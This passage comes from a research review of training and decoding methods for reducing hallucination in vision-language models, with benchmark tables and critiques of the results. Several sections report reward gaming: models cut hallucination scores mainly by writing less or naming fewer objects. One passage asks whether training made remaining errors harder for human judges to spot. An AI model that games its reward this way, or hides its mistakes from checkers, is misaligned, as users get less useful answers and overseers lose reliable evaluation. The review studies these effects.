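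The advantage for the third caption is (0.8 − 0.85) / 0.166 = −0.30. GRPO applies this value to every token in the caption, so it makes "red bicycle" less likely along with "frisbee". The first caption gets the maximum reward although it contains the least detail, and the second gets it despite having the wrong colour. A model trained on this reward could improve its score just by writing less.

GRPO also limits the size of each update, as PPO does, and penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model (*Perception Before Reasoning*, 2025). If all four captions had the same reward, their advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, leaves out such groups.

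GRPO needs about half as much memory as PPO, according to *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026). With a checkable reward, GRPO keeps only the policy and the reference model in memory, as DPO does, so its extra computation compared with DPO comes mainly from generating the responses.

### Rewards that make answers shorter

*Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these algorithms with DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. For DPO, a larger model labeled responses sampled from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The online methods used 5,000 COCO images, each labeled for the presence or absence of 160 kinds of object. A larger model made these labels, and people checked samples of them.

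The caption score in the next table is the harmonic mean of the share of mentioned objects that are in the image and the share of annotated objects that the caption mentions. A caption therefore needs to be both accurate and complete to score well.

| Training | Caption score, AMBER | Caption score, COCO | AMBER accuracy (yes/no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9% |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8% |
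| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8% |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 83.1% |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4% |

GRPO and DAPO made the captions worse overall by making them less informative. When asked for detail, the untrained model gave an average of 41.6 separate facts, compared with 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO. DPO slightly improved the captions but greatly reduced accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

SCAPO, Long and colleagues' method, splits each response into short segments and scores each one separately. A segment with any hallucinated object gets a penalty, and one that mentions no objects gets a separate penalty for being uninformative. Other segments earn a reward for each new object and a smaller one for each repeated object. In the third park caption, "with a red bicycle behind him" would earn a reward even though "and a frisbee on the grass" would not.

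With SCAPO, the model described more of what was in the AMBER images (coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%), while the share of mentioned objects that were wrong barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%. On MMHal-Bench, which asks about more than objects, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a difference of six questions out of 96.

Training accounts for little of the improvement on yes-or-no questions. Long and colleagues had the trained model describe the image before answering. Doing the same with the untrained model raised its accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%, and training added only another half a percentage point.

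### Adding coverage to the reward

*SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's comparison of whole responses but designs the reward to discourage short answers. It compares each new response with one from the untrained model. The reward falls if the new response hallucinates objects, omits correct objects that the untrained model's response mentioned, repeats itself or is less than 35% as long. The reward rises if the new response mentions more of the annotated objects.

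SARGO then adjusts the advantage for each token. The model calculates the token's probability with and without a list of the objects in the image and several human captions. If this information makes a token more likely, SARGO strengthens the token's reward in a good response and weakens its penalty in a bad one. In the third park caption, "bicycle" would get a smaller penalty than "frisbee". The adjustment applies only when the response's overall reward and hallucination score are both better than average or both worse.

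Li and colleagues trained three open models from 2025 on 10,000 COCO images, with eight responses per image. The total of 80,000 responses is about a third of the number in LLaVA-RLHF's PPO run, but they don't report the training time. The table shows hallucination rate and coverage on AMBER. SymMPO is a preference method from 2025, and GRPO uses SARGO's reward without its per-token adjustment.

| Training | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma3-4B |
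|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% / 74.2% | 60.5% / 74.7% | 54.0% / 68.7% |
| mDPO | 44.1% / 68.8% | 43.6% / 68.8% | 52.8% / 69.0% |
| On-policy alignment DPO | 38.5% / 66.6% | 51.5% / 71.8% | 43.0% / 65.7% |
| SymMPO | 36.5% / 66.9% | 39.3% / 68.2% | 53.2% / 68.7% |
| GRPO | 46.4% / 71.5% | 43.3% / 74.2% | 46.7% / 69.5% |
| SARGO | 36.7% / 76.2% | 40.1% / 76.3% | 35.6% / 70.2% |

GRPO never had a lower hallucination rate than the best preference method, but its coverage was always higher. On the two Qwen models, SARGO's hallucination rate was about the same as SymMPO's, and its coverage was 8 to 9 points higher. On Gemma, SARGO was clearly the best on both measures.

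The gains also extended beyond the objects the reward counts. GPT-4o-mini checked whole sentences against detailed annotations and found hallucinations in 34.5% of the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B's sentences. The rate was 28.8% after SymMPO, 25.2% after GRPO and 13.7% after SARGO.

This is the strongest result for online training, but it doesn't show that the algorithm alone caused the improvement. SARGO used human object labels and captions for every training image, while the preference methods followed their original settings, and plain DPO was not among them. A fairer test would use the same human annotations to build DPO pairs from the model's own responses.

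The reward also needs careful design. When Li and colleagues removed the part that discourages short and repetitive responses, Qwen3-VL-4B learned to give extremely short answers. Its hallucination rate dropped to 6.8%, but its coverage fell to 58.0%.

### Rewarding correct answers

For questions with a known answer, the simplest checkable reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Staying VIGILant* that this can reward a model for ignoring the image. For example, a model that guesses an apple is red because most apples are gets a reward of 1 if the apple is red. This is partly why they use DPO, which makes it easy to compare the same response with and without access to the image. GRPO would need extra responses generated without the image, which would take more compute.

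The objection is sound in principle, but how much it matters depends on the questions. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with DAPO on 2,728 questions, most of them about hallucinated claims. A model that guessed from what is usual would often get such questions wrong. They ran the experiments on eight RTX 5880 GPUs and did not compare the results with DPO.

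| Model | Accuracy on the new questions | COCO captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.5% → 70.0% | 36.8% → 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.9% → 77.8% | 33.4% → 30.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.7% → 77.3% | 29.6% → 28.8% |

Training on answers made the models much better at similar questions, but only slightly reduced hallucination when they described an image freely.

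The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Ten people looked at 100 hallucinated sentences from each version of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, along with the images. They detected 70% of the untrained model's errors and 60% of the errors after DAPO. Training could have caused this drop just by removing the obvious errors, which would leave a larger share of subtle ones even if the model had not learned to hide its mistakes.

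Pang and colleagues responded by giving larger penalties for errors that people tend to miss. Five people had judged each claim, and the penalty for a wrong answer is proportional to the share who misjudged the claim, so an error that fooled three people gets three times the penalty of one that fooled one person. After this training, people detected 77% of the remaining hallucinations, and accuracy on the questions also rose slightly in all three models.

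### Does training for long reasoning make hallucination worse?

Developers also use GRPO to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Several studies suggest that long reasoning draws the model's attention away from the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) artificially lengthened a model's reasoning and found that the model paid less attention to the image and more to the instructions. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found a similar shift when it compared reasoning models with the models they were built from.

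A model may need to pay little attention to the image to get a detail right, so less attention doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence, finding that models hallucinated about five times as often in steps where their reasoning wandered into loose associations as in normal reasoning. When the models wrote the answer, less than 4% of their attention went to the image and most of it went to the reasoning, so an invented detail could easily carry over. Conversely, *Seeing Through the Chain* found that reasoning free of hallucination almost always led to an answer free of it.

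These results show a risk in long reasoning, but they don't show that reinforcement learning itself makes visual perception less accurate. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025), GRPO raised the average score on a range of image benchmarks by 3.1 points more than supervised fine-tuning did. Image encoders from the GRPO-trained models were also better at classifying images and outlining objects, though none of these tests measures hallucination directly. Pang and colleagues found small reductions in caption hallucination, which is evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers must increase hallucination.

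Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in both training and output length, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (April 2026) reported finding no earlier systematic study of how hallucination affects these models during training.

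## Do cheaper methods reduce hallucination as much?

The best preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 hallucinate far less than versions that use cheaper methods. But training on weaker preference data doesn't consistently beat those methods, and supervised fine-tuning often provides half or more of the improvement credited to preference training. Contrastive decoding, a popular cheaper method, seems to reduce hallucination less than setting the model to always choose its most probable next word.

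### Several remedies on one base model

In the RLAIF-V paper, Yu and colleagues compared their method with other remedies for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three of these use no preference pairs:

- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the scores that the model gives each word when the image is noisy.
- OPERA adds a penalty to the scores of candidate words when the model seems to put too much trust in a few of its earlier tokens.
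- The end-of-sentence fix, called Less-is-more, is a light form of retraining. It filters the training data and changes how the loss treats the token that ends a response, so that the model learns better when to stop.

The table gives the share of responses with a hallucination. People judged the responses for MHumanEval.

| Remedy | Preference pairs | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMHal-Bench |
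|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 54.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| VCD | No | 48.8% | 67.1% | 54.2% |
| OPERA | No | 45.1% | 63.0% | 54.2% |
| End-of-sentence fix | No | 40.3% | 63.7% | 50.0% |
| POVID | Yes | 48.1% | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| HA-DPO | Yes | 39.9% | 53.4% | 60.4% |
| RLAIF-V | Yes | 10.5% | 44.5% | 32.3% |

POVID, whose rejected responses contain errors invented by GPT-4V, did worse than OPERA and the end-of-sentence fix on all three benchmarks. HA-DPO clearly beat the cheap remedies in human evaluation, but it did worse than all of them on MMHal-Bench, and it barely changed AMBER scores when Yang and colleagues retested it.

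RLAIF-V lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 44 points, compared with 14 for the best of the cheaper methods. With human judges, it lowered the rate by 23 points, compared with 4. Preference training can therefore reduce hallucination much more than the cheaper methods, but only with good preference pairs.

### How contrastive decoding works

At each step, VCD runs the model twice, once with the original image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v^*$, and combines the two scores $z$ for each possible next token $y$:

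$$z_{\text{cd}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\, z(y \mid v, x) - \alpha\, z(y \mid v^*, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt together with the text so far, and $\alpha$, usually 1, sets the strength of the contrast. In theory, a model given a noisy image has to rely on what usually appears in such scenes, so subtracting those scores should remove that influence and leave what comes from the image itself.

Suppose the model has begun a sentence about the park photograph with "On the grass is a". With the clear image, "frisbee" scores 4.0 and "backpack" 3.8, so the model would probably hallucinate a frisbee. With the noisy image, the scores are 3.9 and 2.5. The score for "frisbee" barely changes because it comes mostly from the model's learned association between parks and frisbees. The combined scores are 2 × 4.0 − 3.9 = 4.1 for "frisbee" and 2 × 3.8 − 2.5 = 5.1 for "backpack", so the backpack, which is actually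 in the photograph, now scores higher.

Subtraction can also promote a nonsensical word that scores very badly with the noisy image. VCD therefore applies a plausibility constraint, which keeps only tokens whose probability with the clear image is at least $\beta$ times that of the most probable token. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, if the top token has a probability of 60%, the constraint removes every token below 6%.

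Other versions differ mainly in how they make the second set of scores. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image clear but adds a misleading instruction to the prompt. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative image tokens after the model's first few layers, so its second run is shorter than VCD's.

### Where the gains from contrastive decoding come from

Two studies argue that these methods improve benchmark scores for reasons that have little to do with hallucination. Their argument depends on the difference between greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and sampling, which picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

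*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that VCD makes a model answer "yes" more often. On POPE, where half of the correct answers are yes, LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding said yes to only 39.2% of the questions about random objects in COCO images. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial questions about GQA images, the model already said yes 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

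This happens because the model mostly answers "no" to these questions when the image is noisy, so subtracting those scores pushes the final answer towards "yes". VCD's designers expected noise to make the model hallucinate more objects instead.

Yin and colleagues tested whether this shift could explain the gains by building two sham methods that do nothing about hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no are close. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the COCO version of POPE.

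| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| Prompt asking for yes | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Close calls changed to yes | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

Changing answers to yes when the model only narrowly favored no worked better than VCD on all three sets. On the adversarial set, it was also no worse than greedy decoding, while VCD was less accurate than greedy decoding.

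The plausibility constraint explains much of the rest. Many papers compare contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely answer. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so sampling gives the same answer as greedy decoding.

Yin and colleagues tested the constraint without any subtraction on the GQA questions. The constraint alone provided 75% of VCD's gain over sampling for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 62% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 73% for Qwen-VL. They attribute "nearly all" of the gain to the constraint, which is too strong for these figures, though the shift towards yes may explain some of the rest of the gain.

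Yes-or-no questions are a narrow test, so descriptions matter more. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) tested three models, two of them from 2025, on detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images. The table shows the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object. VCD and SID both include the constraint and use sampling.

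| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on every model and used half as much compute as VCD. On the two newer models, the constraint also did better alone than with either kind of subtraction, so the subtraction seems to have made the descriptions worse.

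A further control supports this. Bendre and colleagues replaced VCD's adjustment to each score with random numbers of a similar size, which contain no information about the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate was 51.4% with the random numbers, compared with 57.2% with VCD itself. On POPE, adding the same constant to every "yes" score gave an accuracy of 86.9%, higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) or any of the three contrastive methods. They picked the constant that worked best on the test questions, which inflates its accuracy, but the constant is the same for every image and so adds no information about what an image shows.

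One of their arguments is weaker. They report that contrastive decoding raises the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowers them, but they count only words that the model went on to write, which leaves out the words that the method suppressed. The choice of word also depends on relative scores, and on LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID raised the scores of real objects by 0.85 on average and those of hallucinated objects by 0.27. It therefore favoured real objects, but not by enough to beat greedy decoding.

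Both studies focus on VCD, ICD and SID, so newer versions may do better. But any method that claims a gain over sampling now also needs to be compared with greedy decoding. Preference training has shown a gain under greedy decoding, which Yang and colleagues used for every model in their retest. In that retest, RLAIF-V more than halved LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate.

### What supervised fine-tuning achieves by itself

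Several preference methods include a round of supervised fine-tuning on good responses. The contribution of this fine-tuning is easy to overlook when a paper compares only the base and final models. The table separates supervised fine-tuning from preference training for on-policy alignment DPO (with LLaVA-1.5-7B), RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF. The figures are hallucination rates, except in the last row, which gives a score from 0 to 6 (higher is better).

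| Method and benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Fine-tuning's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy alignment DPO, AMBER | 34.7% | 23.2% | 11.6% | 50% |
| On-policy alignment DPO, Object HalBench | 55.7% | 28.0% | 13.0% | 65% |
| RLHF-V, MHumanEval, any kind | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% | 50% |
| RLHF-V, MHumanEval, objects | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% | None |
| RLHF-V, MHumanEval, positions | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% | None |
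| RLHF-V, MHumanEval, numbers | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% | 77% |
| LLaVA-RLHF, MMHal-Bench score | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 63% |

For LLaVA-RLHF, the score understates the role of fine-tuning, which provided the entire reduction in the hallucination rate.

Fine-tuning is cheaper in some of these cases than in others. In on-policy alignment DPO, the model imitates responses that someone has already paid to produce and judge, so the result shows a good way to use preference data but doesn't show that the data is unnecessary.

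RLHF-V includes a better test of a cheap alternative. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on VQAv2, an existing set of questions about images with short human answers, which requires no preference labels. This greatly reduced errors in numbers, probably because VQAv2 has many counting questions. It did not reduce hallucinated objects or wrong positions, which fell only after training on the corrections. This fits the argument that training a model to imitate good answers does not teach it what to avoid.

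The gains from fine-tuning may also level off sooner. When Yang and colleagues added training data, the fine-tuned model hardly improved, while the DPO-trained model kept improving. Unlike DPO, however, fine-tuning did not reduce coverage.

Yu and colleagues also tested an even cheaper change, not cropping training images at random. The overall hallucination rate on MHumanEval was 55.5% without cropping and 59.6% with it, a difference of six responses out of 146. But the rate for hallucinated objects, the type of error that cropping should cause, was higher without cropping (21.9% against 18.5%), so the overall gain may be noise.

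### Steering and editing a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces vectors called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to some of them to push the model towards more accurate answers. It doesn't change the model's weights and, unlike VCD, runs the model only once per token.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, build their vectors from the attention heads, the components that gather information from other tokens:

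1. They take questions with known answers from AMBER and another benchmark, SEED, and sort them into four groups by meaning.
2. The model reads each question once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The average difference in activations within a group becomes that group's "truthfulness" vector.
3. An object detector lists what is in an image. The model reads this list with the clear image, then a list of absent objects with a noisy image. The difference gives a "visual perception" vector.
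4. When a user asks a question, the method finds the group closest in meaning. It then adds that group's truthfulness vector and the visual vector to the heads where each has the largest effect.

*Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models* (Suo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HIRE, which trains two small networks, an editor and a router, instead of using fixed vectors. The editor compares activations for clear and noisy images to learn which changes accompany hallucination, then shifts activations in the opposite direction. The router uses each token's activation after the first layer to determine whether that token needs editing.

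Both papers evaluated LLaVA-1.5's detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images. The table shows the share of descriptions that contain a hallucinated object. VTI is an earlier steering method that uses the same vectors for every question.

| Remedy | Dynamic steering paper | HIRE paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 51.3% |
| VCD | 51.0% | 46.8% |
| OPERA | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| VTI | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| The paper's own method | 30.8% | 30.2% |

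The two new methods lowered the rate by about two-fifths, more than VCD or OPERA did. The dynamic steering experiments used greedy decoding (a sampling temperature of 0), so the method's gain can't come from avoiding random choices. VCD showed no gain in the same table, which agrees with the two critiques. HIRE's comparison uses results from earlier papers, so VCD may look better there because the settings differed.

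RLAIF-V reduced hallucination on Object HalBench by about four-fifths. The prompts differ, so the comparison is only rough, but the gap is large. On AMBER, HIRE lowered the hallucination rate from 31.0% to 20.4% while raising coverage from 44.5% to 49.9%. This is a good result for a method that leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

Steering and editing also need some labelled data. The truthfulness vectors depend on questions with known answers. HIRE's router learns from captions produced with different editing choices. A program ranks these captions by their CHAIR scores, which are based on COCO's human annotations. A loss adapted from DPO then trains the router to select the choices that produced the best caption. HIRE is therefore partly a preference method, but it applies preference training to a small add-on instead of the whole model.

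The strength of the steering vectors also has to be tuned. In the experiments, accuracy on POPE improved as the vectors became stronger, then dropped sharply. The search covered eleven strengths for each of the two vectors and six choices for the number of heads, or up to 726 combinations.

### Correcting or choosing answers afterwards

Another approach uses other models to correct the finished answer. Woodpecker, for example, checks the answer with a more accurate question-answering model, then uses GPT-3.5 to merge the results into a revised version. LURE trains a separate model to revise the answer.

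In the RLHF-V paper, Yu and colleagues object that Woodpecker is slow and expensive because it uses much larger models in several stages for every answer. The user also can't start reading the corrected answer until the first model has finished writing. HA-DPO uses a similar correction step, but only to prepare training pairs, so it makes the corrections once instead of for every answer.

A model can also write several answers and keep the best one. Yu and colleagues had a model trained with RLAIF-V score its own answers using DPO's implicit reward, divided by the number of tokens because the undivided reward favours short answers. In one test, they used the 12-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model to pick the best of 64 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than ordinary ones when the reward was undivided and 3.9 words longer when it was divided.

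Choosing the best of 32 answers lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with RLAIF-V from 10.5% to 6.8% on Object HalBench and from 44.5% to 39.7% on MHumanEval, where the drop amounts to seven of 146 responses. Extra computation at answer time can therefore add to the benefit of preference training, but the gain is modest given that the model must generate 32 answers to each question.

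### Direct comparisons with DPO

Few studies compare a cheaper method with DPO on the same model. In Chen and colleagues' test, described earlier, DPO reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench, but a contrastive method that learned from the rejected responses did not.

The HIRE paper reports a closer result between HIRE and DPO on short captions of up to 64 tokens. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated an object in 20.4% of them. HIRE reduced this to 15.2%, and DPO combined with M3ID, another form of contrastive decoding, reduced it to 13.5%. HIRE had a slightly lower share of mentioned objects that were wrong, at 5.4% against 5.7%. The two were nearly tied, but short captions leave less room for error and the DPO result includes the effect of M3ID.

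*Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (Sarker, Sultan and colleagues, August 2026) tested a different way to train on preference pairs. Its method, INFUSE, has two stages. The first makes 100 copies of each image with random parts masked and trains the connector to bring the vectors for the full image closer to the average for the copies. It also trains the language model to move the vector for its own response towards that of the human-corrected response and away from that of the rejected one. The second stage matches images with their correct descriptions and adds ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

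The table compares INFUSE to DPO and to CHiP, the DPO variant with image and phrase comparisons. All three results are for LLaVA-1.6-7B trained on the same data from RLHF-V.

| Training | AMBER, hallucination rate | AMBER, coverage | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 61.0% | 14.1% |
| DPO | 41.4% | 57.1% | 14.0% |
| CHiP | 25.7% | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| INFUSE, first stage | 35.4% | 60.2% | Not reported |
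| INFUSE, both stages | 24.3% | 68.1% | 4.9% |

INFUSE easily beat plain DPO, but CHiP's hallucination rates were nearly as low as INFUSE's. DPO did poorly here, perhaps because the corrected responses came from other models. INFUSE's clearest advantage over CHiP is that the model trained with it described more of each image. Some of that advantage may come from the supervised fine-tuning in INFUSE's second stage, which the experiment doesn't test separately.

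INFUSE also reports a very low hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench (16.0%, against 42.7% for the base model), but these results are harder to trust. The benchmark has equal numbers of questions in its eight categories, so the overall score should equal the average of the category scores. For LLaVA-1.6 trained with INFUSE, the reported overall score is 3.87, but the category scores average 3.43.

Training INFUSE on 2,000 pairs took 6.2 chip-hours, while training CHiP on more than 5,000 took 12.5. Much of the difference comes from INFUSE's smaller dataset. INFUSE is an alternative to DPO's loss, but it still depends on human corrections, so it doesn't avoid the cost of labels.

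### Paying once or paying for every answer

Preference training takes more compute at the start, while most other remedies add compute to every answer. RLAIF-V took 432 chip-hours for LLaVA-1.5-7B, including the time to generate its preference pairs. After training, the model takes the same compute to run as before.

A method that doubles the computing for each answer adds one chip-hour for every chip-hour of ordinary use, so after 432 chip-hours of ordinary use it has used as much extra computing as RLAIF-V. One chip running constantly reaches that point in 18 days, and 100 chips reach it in less than five hours.

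The table shows the same calculation for other methods. The figures for VCD and HIRE are based on the number of arithmetic operations that Suo and colleagues report for long descriptions by LLaVA-1.5. The model normally uses 10.2 trillion operations, compared with 20.5 trillion with VCD and 11.8 trillion with HIRE.

| Method | Extra computing per answer | Ordinary use before the extra cost reaches 432 chip-hours |
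|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | None | Never |
| HIRE | 15% | About 2,800 chip-hours |
| VCD | 100% | 432 chip-hours |
| Best of 32 answers | 3,100% | 14 chip-hours |

HIRE needs little extra computing mainly because of its router. Editing every token would raise the extra computing to 59% and give almost the same hallucination rate. The table excludes the computing needed to train HIRE and to score the 32 answers. The number of arithmetic operations is also only a rough guide to delay, because a chip can sometimes process VCD's two inputs at the same time.

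When a method uses human labels, the labels cost more than the computing. RLHF-V took less than 8 chip-hours to train, and VCD running on one chip would use that much extra computing within a day. But RLHF-V also needed 1,400 human corrections. Assuming $1 per correction and $2 per chip-hour, the corrections would cost as much as 700 chip-hours.

By this calculation, training is the better choice for any model that many people use, especially since RLAIF-V also reduces hallucination far more than VCD does. For a researcher who needs a few hundred descriptions, greedy decoding or a ready-made steering method makes more sense. Training also has to be repeated for each new base model. Reusing existing preference pairs would avoid most of that cost, though pairs from a very different model may work less well.

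The choice of method can also depend on access to the model. Preference training requires the model's weights, steering requires its activations, and contrastive decoding requires its scores for every candidate token. Someone who uses a proprietary model through a paid service often gets only the finished text, so they can only correct the answer or choose among several answers.

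## Do lower hallucination scores mean better answers?

Lower hallucination scores only partly reflect better answers. A model can lower its hallucination rate by naming fewer objects, and a test from November 2026 suggests that this could account for more than half of the improvement on COCO photographs in three preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5. Human judges also find smaller improvements than automatic benchmarks show, and published scores for the same model can differ by 14 points.

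### Fewer false claims, more missed objects

On-policy alignment DPO had the lowest AMBER hallucination rate when Yang and colleagues retested versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but lowered coverage from 51.6% to 47.9%. On POPE's adversarial questions, its precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, while its accuracy over all answers fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

The set has 3,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. The number of answers of each kind follows from these percentages:

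| Object | Model's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 1,194 | 1,025 |
| Present | No | 306 | 475 |
| Absent | Yes | 146 | 47 |
| Absent | No | 1,354 | 1,453 |

After training, the model made 99 fewer false claims but missed 169 more objects. This is an improvement only if a false claim does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a missed object. That may be true for an insurance report, but a blind person asking whether a car is coming would probably prefer a false alarm to a missed car.

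Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, found a similar loss in RLAIF-V, whose accuracy on the three POPE sets was 3.4 to 5.6 points below that of LLaVA-1.5. Lee then shifted the untrained model's yes and no scores so that it answered yes as often as each trained model, and its accuracy came within 0.8 points of theirs. On these questions, training seems mainly to have made the models less likely to answer yes, without making them better at identifying which objects are present.

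### Comparing models at equal coverage

Lee ran a similar test on captions. A model using greedy decoding stops writing when the end token scores higher than every other token. Adding a constant to the end token's score makes the model stop earlier, so it mentions fewer objects. Lee increased the constant until LLaVA-1.5-7B without preference training had the same coverage as each of four preference-trained versions. One of these, CSR, learns from the model's scores for its own responses, adjusted with CLIP.

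The table shows object-level CHAIR, the share of object mentions that are wrong, on 500 COCO images.

| Model | Coverage | Object-level CHAIR | Untrained model at the same coverage | Share of gain from stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.5% | 14.4% | | |
| RLAIF-V | 68.4% | 3.4% | 7.6% | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65.1% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 77% |
| CSR | 66.0% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 76.2% | 12.1% | 10.6% | Too uncertain |

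On a second set of 500 COCO images, the shares for the first three methods were 58%, 61% and 74%. On AMBER, stopping early reproduced all of CSR's gain and 64% of CHAIR-DPO's, but only 20% of RLAIF-V's, because RLAIF-V's coverage had barely fallen.

Lee did not test on-policy alignment DPO, but its loss of coverage on AMBER lies between those of RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO. Interpolating between Lee's results for those two methods suggests, as a rough estimate, that stopping early would reproduce a little over a third of on-policy alignment DPO's gain.

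Comparing captions of equal length would have missed most of the effect. RLAIF-V's captions averaged 93 words, slightly more than the untrained model's 90, but named only 2.2 different kinds of object, compared with 3.2 for the untrained model. When Lee matched captions by word count instead of coverage, stopping early reproduced at most 22% of the gain for RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR.

Repetition also affects the score, because object-level CHAIR counts every mention. The invented park caption names five objects, including a frisbee that isn't there, so its score is 20%. Adding "The man looks relaxed, and the dog is resting" makes seven mentions and lowers the score to 14%, although the caption names no new objects and still includes the frisbee.

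When Lee made RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write longer captions, the models recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost coverage, and at least 94% of the added mentions repeated objects already named. Training had therefore done more than teach them to stop sooner. Of the real objects that the untrained model named, they left out 3% to 7% of the first third it mentioned, compared with 36% to 51% of the last third.

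Even so, preference training did more than make the models cautious. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V's object-level CHAIR was still less than half that of the model without preference training. RLAIF-V was also the only one of the four whose preference for real objects over hallucinated ones depended strongly on being given the correct image.

The case for HA-DPO is weaker. When Lee asked the untrained model to describe the image "briefly" instead of "in detail", its object-level CHAIR fell to 11.5% and its coverage was 79.0%. This small change to the prompt did slightly better than HA-DPO on both measures.

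### The same trade-off without preference training

Methods that change only how a model generates text can also make it more cautious. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these methods on three older models. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the settings with less hallucination also tended to have lower coverage (correlation of 0.73 on COCO captions and 0.70 on AMBER). Each correlation comes from only a handful of methods, so the exact values are uncertain.

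Individual methods can lower coverage a lot. In a comparison in *FADE* (2026), the VISTA method lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object from 49.8% to 19.2%, but also lowered coverage from 80.6% to 62.6%. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) shortened the average caption from 61 words to 30 and lowered coverage from 78% to 70%. It still reduced hallucination when the model was limited to 64 tokens both with and without the method, although captions with the method were still shorter.

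Reducing hallucination also doesn't necessarily improve a model's general ability. Fazli and colleagues tested 18 combinations of method and model on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that can't be answered without the image. Only two combinations gained more than one point in fine-grained perception, and most got worse. Preference training seems less harmful here. Yu and colleagues report that RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5's MMStar score from 33.3 to 35.4, while Lee found no significant change for any of the four trained models.

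Speech recognition provides an extreme example of a model learning to say less. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, often writes words when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) examines a version that other developers fine-tuned with added non-speech audio. The fine-tuned version hallucinated on 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for the original, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. The fine-tuning was supervised, so this isn't direct evidence about training on preference pairs.

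### What human judges find

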